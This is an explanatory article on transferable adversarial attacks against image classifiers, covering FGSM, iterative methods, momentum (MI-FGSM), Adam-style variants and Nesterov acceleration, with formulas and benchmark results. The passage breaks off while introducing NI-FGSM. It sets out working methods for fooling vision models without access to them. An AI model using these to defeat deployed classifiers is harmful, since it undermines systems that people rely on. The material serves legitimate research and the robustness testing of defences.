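# Momentum, Nesterov acceleration and scale invariance in transferable adversarial attacks

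## Adversarial examples and why they transfer between models

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known one comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda made the image classifier GoogLeNet label it a gibbon, although the original and altered pictures look the same to a person.

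Such an image often fools other networks too, including networks with a different architecture or different training images. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker attack a classifier without access to its internal workings. Between 2017 and 2020, researchers found three fairly small changes to the standard attack that make transfer more frequent: accumulating gradients from step to step (momentum), computing the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current image (Nesterov acceleration), and averaging gradients over copies of the image with scaled pixel values (scale invariance).

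In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can't do this and, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) defines the term, can only observe the model's outputs. Many black-box attacks query the model and use those outputs, but a transfer attack can work without them. The attacker uses the gradients of another network, the surrogate model, to make an adversarial image, then submits that image to the victim model.

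An untargeted attack succeeds when the victim model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the victim gives a label the attacker chose in advance. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that targeted examples made with the methods of the time almost never caused another model to give the chosen label.

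The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), limits how far the image may change. It usually applies to the maximum norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so that $\|x^{adv}-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. A colour image has three values per pixel, one for each channel. Any number of values in the image may each change by up to ε. Most studies set ε to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

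The attacker also needs a quantity to push. A classifier first computes one score per class, the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The cross-entropy loss for the true class $y$ is minus the logarithm of its probability:

$$J(x,y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

If the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower this loss, while an untargeted attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

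### One large step or many small ones

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in a single step:

$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss rises with each pixel value. The sign function replaces each rate with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. Discarding the sizes is the best choice under the maximum norm if the loss is roughly linear near the image. A change $\delta_i$ to pixel value $i$ then adds about $g_i\delta_i$ to the loss, where $g_i$ is the gradient for that value. Since $\delta_i$ must lie between −ε and +ε, the best choice is +ε when $g_i$ is positive and −ε when it is negative, regardless of its size. The total gain is about $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$.

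Goodfellow and colleagues also use that sum to explain why faint changes do so much damage. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the perturbation shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon$ fixed, the shift grows with the number of inputs, and a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 inputs.

Real networks are only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original image becomes a poor guide some distance away. The iterative method (I-FGSM), which Kurakin and colleagues proposed under the name "basic iterative method", takes many steps of a smaller size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

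$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\}, \qquad x_0 = x$$

The clipping step works on each pixel value separately. It changes any value more than ε from the original to the nearest value within ε, and keeps every value between 0 and 255.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a close relative. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

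$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\right)$$

where $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\Pi$ moves a point to the nearest allowed one. Under the maximum norm this projection is the same operation as clipping to the budget. The practical difference is the starting point: Mądry and colleagues ran PGD many times from random points inside the budget, in order to explore more of the loss surface, whereas I-FGSM starts from the clean image. As *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes, I-FGSM with $T$ steps of size ε/T cannot leave the budget at all, so it needs no clipping for that purpose. PGD does need it, because of the random start and the free choice of step size.

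If the gradient at a pixel with value 120 is positive, FGSM with a budget of 16 raises the value to 136 in one step. I-FGSM with ten steps of 1.6 reaches 136 only if the gradient is positive at every step. If it is positive at seven steps and negative at three, the steps partly cancel and the value ends at 120 + 4 × 1.6 = 126.4. PGD might start at 129. If the gradient were positive throughout, the fifth step would raise the value to 137, and the projection would return it to 136 and keep it there. Under all three methods, a value that starts at 250 can rise no higher than 255.

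FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full ε, while I-FGSM with ten steps of 1.6 usually does not. Two attacks with the same ε can therefore differ in how much they change the image in total, which matters for the comparisons below.

### Stronger on the surrogate, weaker on the victim

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) found in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* that the more careful attack transferred less well, although one would expect it to transfer better because it follows the loss more closely. They used four networks: two copies of Inception v3 that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training examples, a third Inception v3 with ELU instead of ReLU activations, and Inception v4. For each attack and surrogate, they made adversarial versions of 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images with a budget of 16 and classified them with all four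 networks.

The three attacks were FGSM, the basic iterative method with 20 steps of size 1, and an iterative variant that pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates in percent, as ranges over the four surrogates or the twelve pairs of surrogate and victim. An error means that the network's top label was wrong.

| Attack | Error rate on the surrogate | Transfer rate to victims | Error rate on victims, all images |
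|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 62–70 | 47–59 | 45–55 |
| Basic iterative | 73–79 | 30–46 | 40–51 |
| Iterative, least likely class | 99–100 | 9–15 | 27–35 |

The ranking of the attacks in the first column is reversed in the other two. The method that almost always succeeds on the surrogate is the least effective against the victims.

FGSM's measured lead over the basic iterative method depends on which images are counted. To calculate the transfer rate, Kurakin and colleagues kept only the images that the surrogate classified correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, and measured the share of these that also fooled the victim. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines its "fooling rate" in much the same way, as a share of the examples that fool the source model. With Kurakin's filter, FGSM leads by about 15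 points on average. Over all 1,000 images, the average lead shrinks to under 5 points, and between the two ordinary copies of Inception v3 it is 1 or 2 points. The filter probably inflates FGSM's lead, because FGSM fools the surrogate on fewer images, and those are likely to be easier to attack. The unfiltered rates are also flawed because they include images that the victim gets wrong without any attack, roughly a fifth of the total for Inception v3.

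Later measurements also found that FGSM usually transfers better than I-FGSM, even though I-FGSM fools the surrogate more often. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) tested both attacks on four surrogates. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, I-FGSM fooled Inception v3 itself on 100.0% of images and FGSM on 72.3%, but the same images fooled Inception v4 22.8% of the time for I-FGSM and 28.2% for FGSM. FGSM did better in 22 of the 24 combinations of surrogate and victim, and the victim in both exceptions was Inception v3. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. I-FGSM fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time and FGSM 49.2%, but FGSM did better on all twelve victims, for example by 54.6% to 36.5% on the older VGG-16.

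Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks transfer less well than single-step ones because they overfit to the parameters of one specific network, but said they had not investigated this further. Dong and colleagues took up the same idea, arguing that a single step "underfits" the surrogate because the loss is not linear over so long a distance, while I-FGSM greedily climbs into a poor local maximum that other networks do not share. They designed the momentum method, MI-FGSM, to avoid both problems.

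The number of steps may not fully explain why I-FGSM transfers badly. Liu and colleagues ran an optimiser for 100 iterations on each of five ImageNet networks and let it change the images by about 23 units per pixel value (root mean square), which is more than a budget of 16 allows. Each victim classified between 5% and 39% of the images correctly. A one-step gradient attack of the same size gave a similar result, with 7% to 25% correct. With very small perturbations, the optimiser's images transferred poorly. These tests used only 100 images, but they fit the suspicion that I-FGSM transfers badly in part because it leaves some of its budget unused.

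The perturbation budget ε strongly affects transfer. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the surrogate grew by less than 1%, but the number that also fooled a second Inception v3 grew by more than 20%. Comparisons of transfer attacks are therefore of little use unless all the attacks use the same ε.

### Why examples transfer at all

Dong and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that different models learn similar decision boundaries (the surfaces where the predicted label changes) around a data point. An image that crosses the surrogate's boundary therefore often crosses the victim's too.

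The older explanation of transfer, from Goodfellow and colleagues, was that networks behave almost like linear classifiers, and that training on the same task gives them similar weights. They had some evidence from handwritten digits, where a deep network and a simple softmax classifier gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time when both mislabelled an adversarial digit. The explanation has not held up well on large networks. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet models are nearly orthogonal, which similar weights would not predict, although the decision boundaries do line up. Both can be true because a gradient describes the immediate surroundings of an image, and the boundary lies some way off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, contrary to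 the assumption from which FGSM was derived, although the method still works.

Transfer attacks are also useful to defenders, because white-box tests can overstate how robust a defence is. The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which mixes them into the training data. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) examined an Inception v3 that had been adversarially trained with one-step attacks. A white-box one-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6% on this model, against 69.6% on the ordinary Inception v3. Images made on an ordinary Inception v4 and transferred to the adversarially trained model raised its error rate to 36.3%, so an attacker with no access to the model did better than one with full access. The model had learned a loss surface so sharply curved near the data that its gradients pointed in directions unhelpful to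 an attacker, a failure known as gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues therefore advise testing every defence with both white-box and transfer attacks.

### The standard test

The models that Tramèr and colleagues trained with their own remedy, ensemble adversarial training, are the hardest targets in much of the later literature. Such a model learns from adversarial images made on other, fixed networks as well as on itself, so it cannot protect itself just by making its own gradients less useful to an attacker. Two of the three models were Inception v3 networks. "Ens3" used images from an ordinary Inception v3 and a 50-layer ResNet v2, and "ens4" used images from those two and an Inception-ResNet v2. The third model was an Inception-ResNet v2 that used images from an Inception v3 and an ordinary Inception-ResNet v2. In their worst black-box test, ensemble adversarial training cut the error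 rate of Inception-ResNet v2 from 44.4% to 27.0%. The strongest attacks in that test were FGSM attacks, because the iterative ones transferred poorly.

Dong and colleagues combined these three with four normally trained networks: Inception v3, Inception v4, Inception-ResNet v2 and the 152-layer ResNet v2. These seven became the usual set of models for momentum attacks and their successors. The normally trained networks are much easier to fool. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report on a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, states that one team fooled a held-out Inception v4 with 91.7% of its untargeted images, and the ens3 and ens4 models with 62.8% and 58.1%.

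The usual data are 1,000 images of 299 by 299 pixels in the style of ImageNet, each with a true label and a target label for targeted attacks. The budget is 16, and untargeted attacks take ten steps of 1.6. The score is the attack success rate, which Wang and colleagues define for a set $A$ of adversarial images as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x_i^{adv}\in A} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right]$$

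or in words, the share of all the images to which the tested model $f$ gives a wrong label. Images that failed on the surrogate stay in the count, unlike in Kurakin's transfer rate. In a targeted attack only the chosen label counts as a success.

Wang and colleagues keep the same images, budget and ten steps but update the models. They shrink the images to 224 by 224 pixels and test on four convolutional networks (the family that includes Inception, ResNet and VGG), four vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and five defences. The transformers are much harder to fool with images made on a convolutional surrogate. FGSM images from ResNet-50 fooled the original vision transformer, ViT, 11.9% of the time, and I-FGSM images did so 7.5% of the time.

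## Momentum: stepping along accumulated gradients

I-FGSM discards each gradient after using it, so at a pixel where the gradient keeps changing sign, the steps largely cancel. A momentum method adds up the gradients from successive steps and moves along the total.

The idea comes from numerical optimisation, where Boris Polyak published what became the heavy-ball method in 1964. For an attacker, who wants to raise the loss, it has two lines:

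$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \nabla_x J(x_t,y), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\, g_{t+1}$$

The vector $g$ acts as a velocity. Each step multiplies the old velocity by the decay factor μ (mu) and adds the new gradient. Since $\alpha g_t$ is just the previous move, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, the two lines amount to

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \nabla_x J(x_t,y) + \mu\,(x_t - x_{t-1})$$

which is an ordinary gradient step plus a share of the last move. The point behaves like a heavy ball, which doesn't turn at once when the slope under it changes. On a long, narrow ridge, for instance, the gradient points mostly across the ridge, first one way and then the other. These components largely cancel in the velocity, while the smaller component along the ridge builds up.

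For convex problems, the heavy-ball method reaches the optimum faster than plain gradient steps under mild conditions. Dong and colleagues also hoped that the velocity would carry the image past small humps and poor local maxima of the surrogate's loss.

### The algorithm

MI-FGSM, the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method, needs a surrogate model, an image $x$ with its true label $y$, a budget ε, a number of steps $T$ and a decay factor μ. It works as follows:

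1. Set the step size to $\alpha = \epsilon/T$, the accumulated gradient to $g_0 = 0$ and the starting image to $x_0 = x$.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla_x J(x_t,y)$ on the surrogate.
3. Divide the gradient by its L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all its entries, and add the result to the decayed total:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\|_1}$$

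4. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of the sign of the total:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken $T$ steps, and return $x_T$.

As with I-FGSM, steps of this size need no clipping to the budget, only to the valid range of pixel values.

I-FGSM doesn't need the division in step 3 because the sign function ignores the gradient's size, but size matters in a running total. Dong and colleagues added the division because they noticed that the scale of the gradients varied between steps. The cross-entropy loss makes such variation likely. Its derivative with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. This is close to zero while the surrogate is confident in the right label and close to −1 once the attack has fooled it. If $p_y$ falls from 0.99 to 0.01 during an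 attack, the derivative becomes 99 times larger in magnitude, and the last gradients could outweigh the first. The division makes the absolute values in each gradient sum to 1. Dong and colleagues say that other norms would work too.

With μ = 0, each step drops the old total and uses only the sign of the current gradient. Dividing a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its signs, so MI-FGSM with μ = 0 is exactly I-FGSM.

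The sign step also changes the role of μ. In the heavy-ball method, μ = 1 means there is no friction, so the steps keep growing under a steady gradient and can oscillate around a peak without settling. In MI-FGSM, each pixel value moves by α however large the accumulated gradient is. μ therefore affects only the direction of each move, and an attacker can set it to 1 or higher.

### A two-pixel example

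In this example, an image has two pixel values whose normalised gradients alternate between (0.3, 0.7) and (0.4, −0.6). The table shows four iterations of both attacks, with μ = 1 for MI-FGSM. A plus means the attack raises the pixel value by one step, and a minus means it lowers the value by one step.

| Step | Normalised gradient | I-FGSM | Accumulated gradient | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
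| 1 | (0.3, 0.7) | (+, +) | (0.3, 0.7) | (+, +) |
| 2 | (0.4, −0.6) | (+, −) | (0.7, 0.1) | (+, +) |
| 3 | (0.3, 0.7) | (+, +) | (1.0, 0.8) | (+, +) |
| 4 | (0.4, −0.6) | (+, −) | (1.4, 0.2) | (+, +) |

Both attacks move the first pixel up four times, which at the usual step size of 1.6 makes 6.4. I-FGSM leaves the second pixel where it began. MI-FGSM moves it up four times as well, because the running sums 0.7, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2 all stay positive. The average gradient at this pixel is only 0.05, but it is positive, and MI-FGSM follows the average where I-FGSM follows each reversal. (The example fixes the gradients in advance. In a real attack the two images would differ after the second step, and so would their gradients.)

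The result depends on μ. The accumulated gradient of the second pixel after two steps is $0.7\mu - 0.6$, which is positive only if μ is above 6/7, or about 0.86. After four steps it is $(1+\mu^2)(0.7\mu - 0.6)$, which changes sign at the same value. With μ = 0.5, the accumulated gradients over the four steps are 0.7, −0.25, 0.58 and −0.31, so the second pixel goes up and down as it does under I-FGSM.

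### How much weight old gradients keep

Let $u_k$ be the normalised gradient that enters at step $k$. Substituting the update rule into itself gives

$$g_t = u_t + \mu\, u_{t-1} + \mu^2 u_{t-2} + \dots + \mu^{t-1}u_1 = \sum_{k=1}^{t}\mu^{\,t-k}u_k$$

With μ = 1, the total is the unweighted sum of all gradients so far, so the newest of t gradients has 1/t of the weight. The tenth gradient can therefore change the direction at a pixel only if the previous nine nearly cancel there or if it is large compared with them.

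With μ below 1, the coefficients form a geometric series with the sum

$$1 + \mu + \dots + \mu^{t-1} = \frac{1-\mu^t}{1-\mu}$$

which levels off at $1/(1-\mu)$ as the number of steps grows. For μ = 0.9 the limit is 10, so in a long attack the total behaves roughly like a sum over the last ten gradients. An attack of ten steps ends before it gets there, with a total weight of 6.5. The following table gives the shares of the newest and the oldest gradient after ten steps.

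| Decay factor μ | Total weight | Share of the newest gradient | Share of the oldest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 15% | 6% |
| 1 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1,023 | 0.1% | 50% |

When the decay factor μ is zero, the attack is I-FGSM. When μ is above 1, the oldest gradients have the most weight. If μ is very large, the sign of the first gradient determines every step, and the attack becomes FGSM split into ten steps.

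Wiyatno and colleagues describe the accumulated gradient as a scaled exponential moving average, which is accurate for μ below 1. Such an average multiplies each new gradient by 1 − μ before adding it, so it equals the accumulated gradient times 1 − μ and has the same signs. At μ = 1 this factor is zero, so the description no longer fits.

Dong and colleagues tried every value of μ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, running ten-step attacks with Inception v3 as the surrogate. On each of three normally trained victims, the success rate rose to a single peak at around μ = 1, the value at which all gradients count equally, and then fell. A peak between the extremes makes sense, since the attacks at both ends of the range transfer poorly, but its location is an empirical finding from one surrogate and one number of steps. Most later work has kept μ = 1.

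### The measured gain

Dong and colleagues used the usual budget and number of steps in their main experiment, with μ = 1. All seven models in the standard test classified the 1,000 clean images correctly, so existing errors do not inflate the success rates. The table gives untargeted success rates in percent for adversarial images made on Inception v3.

| Victim | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
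| Inception v3 (white-box) | 72.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Inception v4 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 48.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2 | 19.9 | 48.0 |
| ResNet v2, 152 layers | 25.3 | 16.2 | 35.6 |
| Inception v3, ens3 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 15.1 |
| Inception v3, ens4 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 15.2 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | 4.8 | 4.1 | 7.8 |

MI-FGSM keeps the white-box strength of I-FGSM and transfers far better than either FGSM or I-FGSM. The same held for the other three surrogates. MI-FGSM had a higher success rate than FGSM in all 24 combinations of surrogate and victim, and more than doubled the rate of I-FGSM in 20 of them.

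Doubling the success rate is a smaller gain against the ensemble adversarially trained models, because the starting rates are so low. Momentum added between 19 and 41 percentage points to I-FGSM's success rate on normally trained victims, but only 4 to 17 points on the adversarially trained ones. The highest rate against any of these three was 26.1%, on ens3 with Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate. Dong and colleagues call the single-surrogate attack ineffective against such models and turned to attacking several surrogates at once.

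Momentum also helps without the sign function. Dong and colleagues built a version that limits the Euclidean length (L2 norm) of the perturbation. Each step moves along $g_{t+1}/\|g_{t+1}\|_2$, so pixels with larger accumulated gradients change more. When examples made on Inception v3 were tested on Inception v4, the one-step L2 attack succeeded on 41.0% of images, the iterative one on 39.9% and the momentum one on 67.6%. Against the three adversarially trained models, momentum raised the iterative attack's success rates from 11–19% to 34–46%. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because the budget was looser. The perturbation could have a total length of $16\sqrt{N}$ for an image with $N$ pixel values, which limits the average change but lets single values change by more than 16.

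Other groups have reproduced the main result. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured success rates of 27.5% for I-FGSM and 54.3% for MI-FGSM when transferring from Inception v3 to Inception v4. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* tests momentum with half the usual budget, a 34-layer ResNet as the surrogate and some newer victim models. Momentum raised the success rate from 20.6% to 36.8% on Inception v3 and from 13.5% to 26.0% on the vision transformer Swin-T.

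Momentum adds almost no overhead, since the attack needs the same number of gradients as I-FGSM and stores only one extra array the size of the image. In the same test, I-FGSM took 20.7 seconds and MI-FGSM took 20.9.

### More steps and larger budgets

With a single step, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM are the same attack because there are no earlier gradients to accumulate. Dong and colleagues increased the number of steps from one to ten, again with images made on Inception v3 and a budget of 16. The black-box success rate of I-FGSM gradually fell, while that of MI-FGSM stayed high, which they took as support for their overfitting argument. They also found that successive steps of MI-FGSM are more similar to each other than those of I-FGSM. They suggest that these steadier directions, or the larger perturbations that result, may explain the better transfer.

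The protection may not last indefinitely. Yin and colleagues extended the range to 20 steps and found that the black-box success rates of the iterative attacks they compared, including MI-FGSM, declined as the number of steps grew. Running MI-FGSM for more steps therefore won't necessarily help an attacker.

Dong and colleagues also varied the budget from 1 to 40. As it grew, all three attacks fooled the 152-layer ResNet more often. Their success rates rose roughly linearly, and MI-FGSM's rose fastest, so MI-FGSM can reach a given success rate with a smaller perturbation. The step size was fixed at 1, so a larger budget also meant more steps. That probably held I-FGSM back, because its adversarial examples transfer less well as steps are added.

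### The 2017 competition

The NIPS 2017 contest tested the method on defences that its inventors had not chosen. Google Brain, the organiser, ran every submitted attack against the submitted defences on 5,000 secret images, with perturbation budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16. Each attack had 500 seconds per batch of 100 images and could not query the defences. Its score was the share of image-defence pairs in which the defence mislabelled the image.

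The untargeted track drew 91 submissions. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University that included Dong and several of his co-authors, won it with MI-FGSM at ten steps and μ = 1. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, the team scored 0.782, against 0.346 for the organisers' FGSM baseline. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of momentum, because the winning entry also attacked an ensemble of eight surrogates, four of which had some form of adversarial training, and no other entry differed from it only in lacking momentum.

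The winning margin was also small. The runner-up scored 0.777 and did much better in the worst case. Its lowest success rate against any one defence was 34.1% of images, compared with 13.6% for TSAIL's attack.

### Adam and other rescaling methods

If momentum helps, a better optimiser might help more. Dong and colleagues compared making an adversarial example to training a network, with the surrogates as the training data and transfer as generalisation, and they suggested borrowing further tricks from training. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, was an obvious candidate. It keeps two running averages for each pixel value, here written with the normalised gradient $u_t$:

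$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,u_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,u_t^2$$

Adam then moves each pixel in proportion to $m_t/(\sqrt{v_t}+\delta)$, where the tiny constant δ prevents division by zero. The average $m$ is momentum again, with β₁ in place of μ. Adam adds the division by $\sqrt{v}$, the typical size of the gradient at that pixel, which enlarges the steps for pixels whose gradients are small but consistent.

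In the two-pixel example, the accumulated gradient after four steps was (1.4, 0.2). The root mean square of the four gradients is about 0.35 for the first pixel and 0.65 for the second. An Adam-like method would divide the accumulated gradient by these values, which gives roughly 4.0 and 0.3. It would therefore move the first pixel about 13 times as far as the second, whereas MI-FGSM moves both by the same amount.

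This difference disappears if the attack then takes the sign. Since $\sqrt{v}+\delta$ is always positive, the quotient has the same sign as $m$, so Adam with a sign step is MI-FGSM with a decay factor of β₁. Yin and colleagues make this point, which means an Adam attack must drop the sign function to differ from MI-FGSM.

Liu and colleagues used Adam in 2016, before MI-FGSM existed, with a learning rate of 4 for the larger perturbations. They did not hold the images to a fixed maximum-norm budget, so their results provide little evidence on whether Adam beats momentum at equal ε.

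Yin and colleagues made the comparison at equal ε. Their attack, AI-FGM, scales each Adam step to a set Euclidean length and clips the image to the budget. The steps shrink over time. With β₁ = 0.99 and β₂ = 0.999, the first is about three times as long as the tenth. From Inception v3 to Inception v4, AI-FGM reached 60.7%, against 54.3% for MI-FGSM. It beat MI-FGSM in all 24 combinations of surrogate and victim, by 1 to 6 points.

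It isn't clear how much of this lead comes from Adam's rescaling, because AI-FGM also drops the sign function and uses shrinking steps, and Yin and colleagues did not test plain momentum with those two changes. When they varied the two decay factors, transfer depended more on β₁, which controls momentum, than on β₂, which controls the rescaling. Transfer was best with both close to 1, which agrees with Dong and colleagues' finding that old gradients should keep nearly their full weight.

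*Making Adversarial Examples More Transferable and Indistinguishable* (2020) replaces the L1 normalisation and plain momentum with a modified form of Adam's two averages, and the sign function with the hyperbolic tangent. The hyperbolic tangent is close to +1 or −1 for large inputs, like the sign function, but roughly proportional to the input for small ones, so pixels with a weak signal move less. The paper claims that this makes the perturbation smaller without lowering the success rate.

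The work on adaptive matrices starts from the observation that the sign function rescales its input. The sign of a number is the number divided by the square root of its square, so I-FGSM already divides each pixel's gradient by its current size. If the attack divides by an average over all past steps instead, it becomes AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam.

The change was meant to make the attack converge, because a method with fixed steps cannot settle on a maximum. If the loss peaks at a pixel value of 125 and the attack starts at 120 with steps of 1.6, it reaches 124.8, jumps to 126.4 and then alternates between the two. The paper proposes AdaMI, which divides the accumulated gradient by a running average of its past size, and proves that it converges if the loss is concave and the steps shrink over time. The loss of a neural network is not concave in general, although the paper argues that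 it can be treated as concave within a small budget. The victim model's loss may also peak at a different point from the surrogate's.

The experiments in the same paper help separate the effects of momentum and rescaling. The table gives success rates in percent for a budget of 8, ten steps and a 34-layer ResNet as the surrogate. AdaMI-G is the version closest to Adam.

| Attack | Momentum | Divides by | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Swin-T | Inception-ResNet v2, ens. adv. trained |
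|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | no | current gradient (sign) | 20.6 | 10.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| AdaGrad | no | past gradients | 21.4 | 10.4 | 14.4 | 9.2 |
| MI-FGSM | yes | current total (sign) | 36.8 | 23.4 | 26.0 | 15.1 |
| AdaMI-G | yes | past gradients | 37.8 | 21.8 | 24.2 | 15.8 |
| AdaMI | yes | past totals | 38.4 | 24.6 | 28.0 | 15.5 |

Momentum accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Over the seven victims in the full comparison, it added 6 to 22 points to I-FGSM, while rescaling without momentum added at most 3.5. With momentum, the Adam-like version beat MI-FGSM on three victims and did worse on four. AdaMI beat MI-FGSM on all seven, but by less than 2.5 points on six. With 1,000 images, a rate near 37% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, although using the same images for both attacks makes the comparison somewhat more precise. The researchers also tuned AdaMI's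 averaging parameter partly for transferability but left MI-FGSM at its standard settings.

The small gains came with more noticeable changes to the images. The paper measures these changes with the Fréchet Inception distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is zero when the statistics match. The distance was 11.7 for I-FGSM, 30.3 for MI-FGSM, 34.6 for AdaMI and 37.3 for AdaMI-G.

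## Nesterov acceleration: taking the gradient at a look-ahead point

By the later steps of an MI-FGSM attack, old gradients make up most of the accumulated total, so they largely determine the next move before the attack computes a new gradient. In 1983 the mathematician Yurii Nesterov published a method that takes advantage of this. It computes the gradient at the point momentum alone would reach, instead of at the current position, and uses that gradient to correct the move.

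Let $v_t$ be the last move, $x_t - x_{t-1}$. For somebody who wants to raise a loss, one step of Nesterov's method is

$$v_{t+1} = \mu\, v_t + \alpha \nabla_x J(x_t + \mu\, v_t,\, y), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

The heavy-ball method differs only in computing the gradient at $x_t$.

Suppose a loss peaks at position 10 and its gradient at position $x$ is $10 - x$. The point is at 9, its last move was +2, μ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. Momentum alone would carry the point to 10.8. The heavy-ball method uses the gradient at 9, which is +1, so it lengthens the move by 0.5 and the point lands on 11.3. Nesterov's method uses the gradient at 10.8, which is −0.8 because 10.8 is past the peak, so it shortens the move by 0.4 and the point lands on 10.4.

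The same calculation works for any loss with constant curvature. If the gradient falls by $h$ for every unit of distance, the gradient at the look-ahead point is $h\mu v_t$ lower than the current one, and the step becomes

$$v_{t+1} = \mu\,(1-\alpha h)\, v_t + \alpha \nabla_x J(x_t,y)$$

Nesterov's method is therefore the heavy-ball method with a smaller decay factor in directions where the loss curves sharply. In the example, the factor drops from 0.9 to 0.45. Along flat directions $h$ is close to zero, and the point keeps nearly all its momentum.

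### The convergence rate

Nesterov proved his result for minimising convex functions, which is the same problem as maximising concave ones. The theorem assumes that the loss is concave and smooth, where smooth means that the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between any two points. With a step size of $1/L$ and a momentum factor that rises towards 1, for instance as $(k-2)/(k+1)$ at step $k$, the gap between the highest possible loss and the loss after $k$ steps satisfies

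$$J(x^*) - J(x_k) \le \frac{2L\,\|x_0 - x^*\|_2^2}{(k+1)^2}$$

where $x^*$ is a maximum. This is the O(1/k²) rate. For plain gradient steps the corresponding bound is $L\|x_0-x^*\|_2^2/(2k)$, so doubling the number of steps halves the bound for plain steps but cuts it to roughly a quarter for Nesterov's method. No method that relies only on gradients can guarantee a better order than 1/k² for all smooth convex problems with many variables.

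Polyak proved faster convergence for the heavy-ball method only near the optimum of a well-behaved function, whereas Nesterov's bound holds from any starting point and for all smooth convex functions.

### The algorithm

Since an attack is also an optimisation problem, a better optimiser might produce better attacks. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, followed this reasoning and put Nesterov's look-ahead into MI-FGSM. Their attack is the Nesterov iterative fast gradient sign method, NI-FGSM. It starts from $g_0 = 0$ and $x_0 = x$, and each step has three lines:

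$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha\,\mu\, g_t$$

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes},y)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_t^{nes},y)\|_1}$$

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

The last two lines are the same as in MI-FGSM, except that the gradient is computed at the look-ahead image $x_t^{nes}$. The attack uses that image only to compute the gradient, and the step still starts from $x_t$. NI-FGSM needs one gradient per step, as MI-FGSM does. The two attacks take the same first step because there is no accumulated gradient yet.

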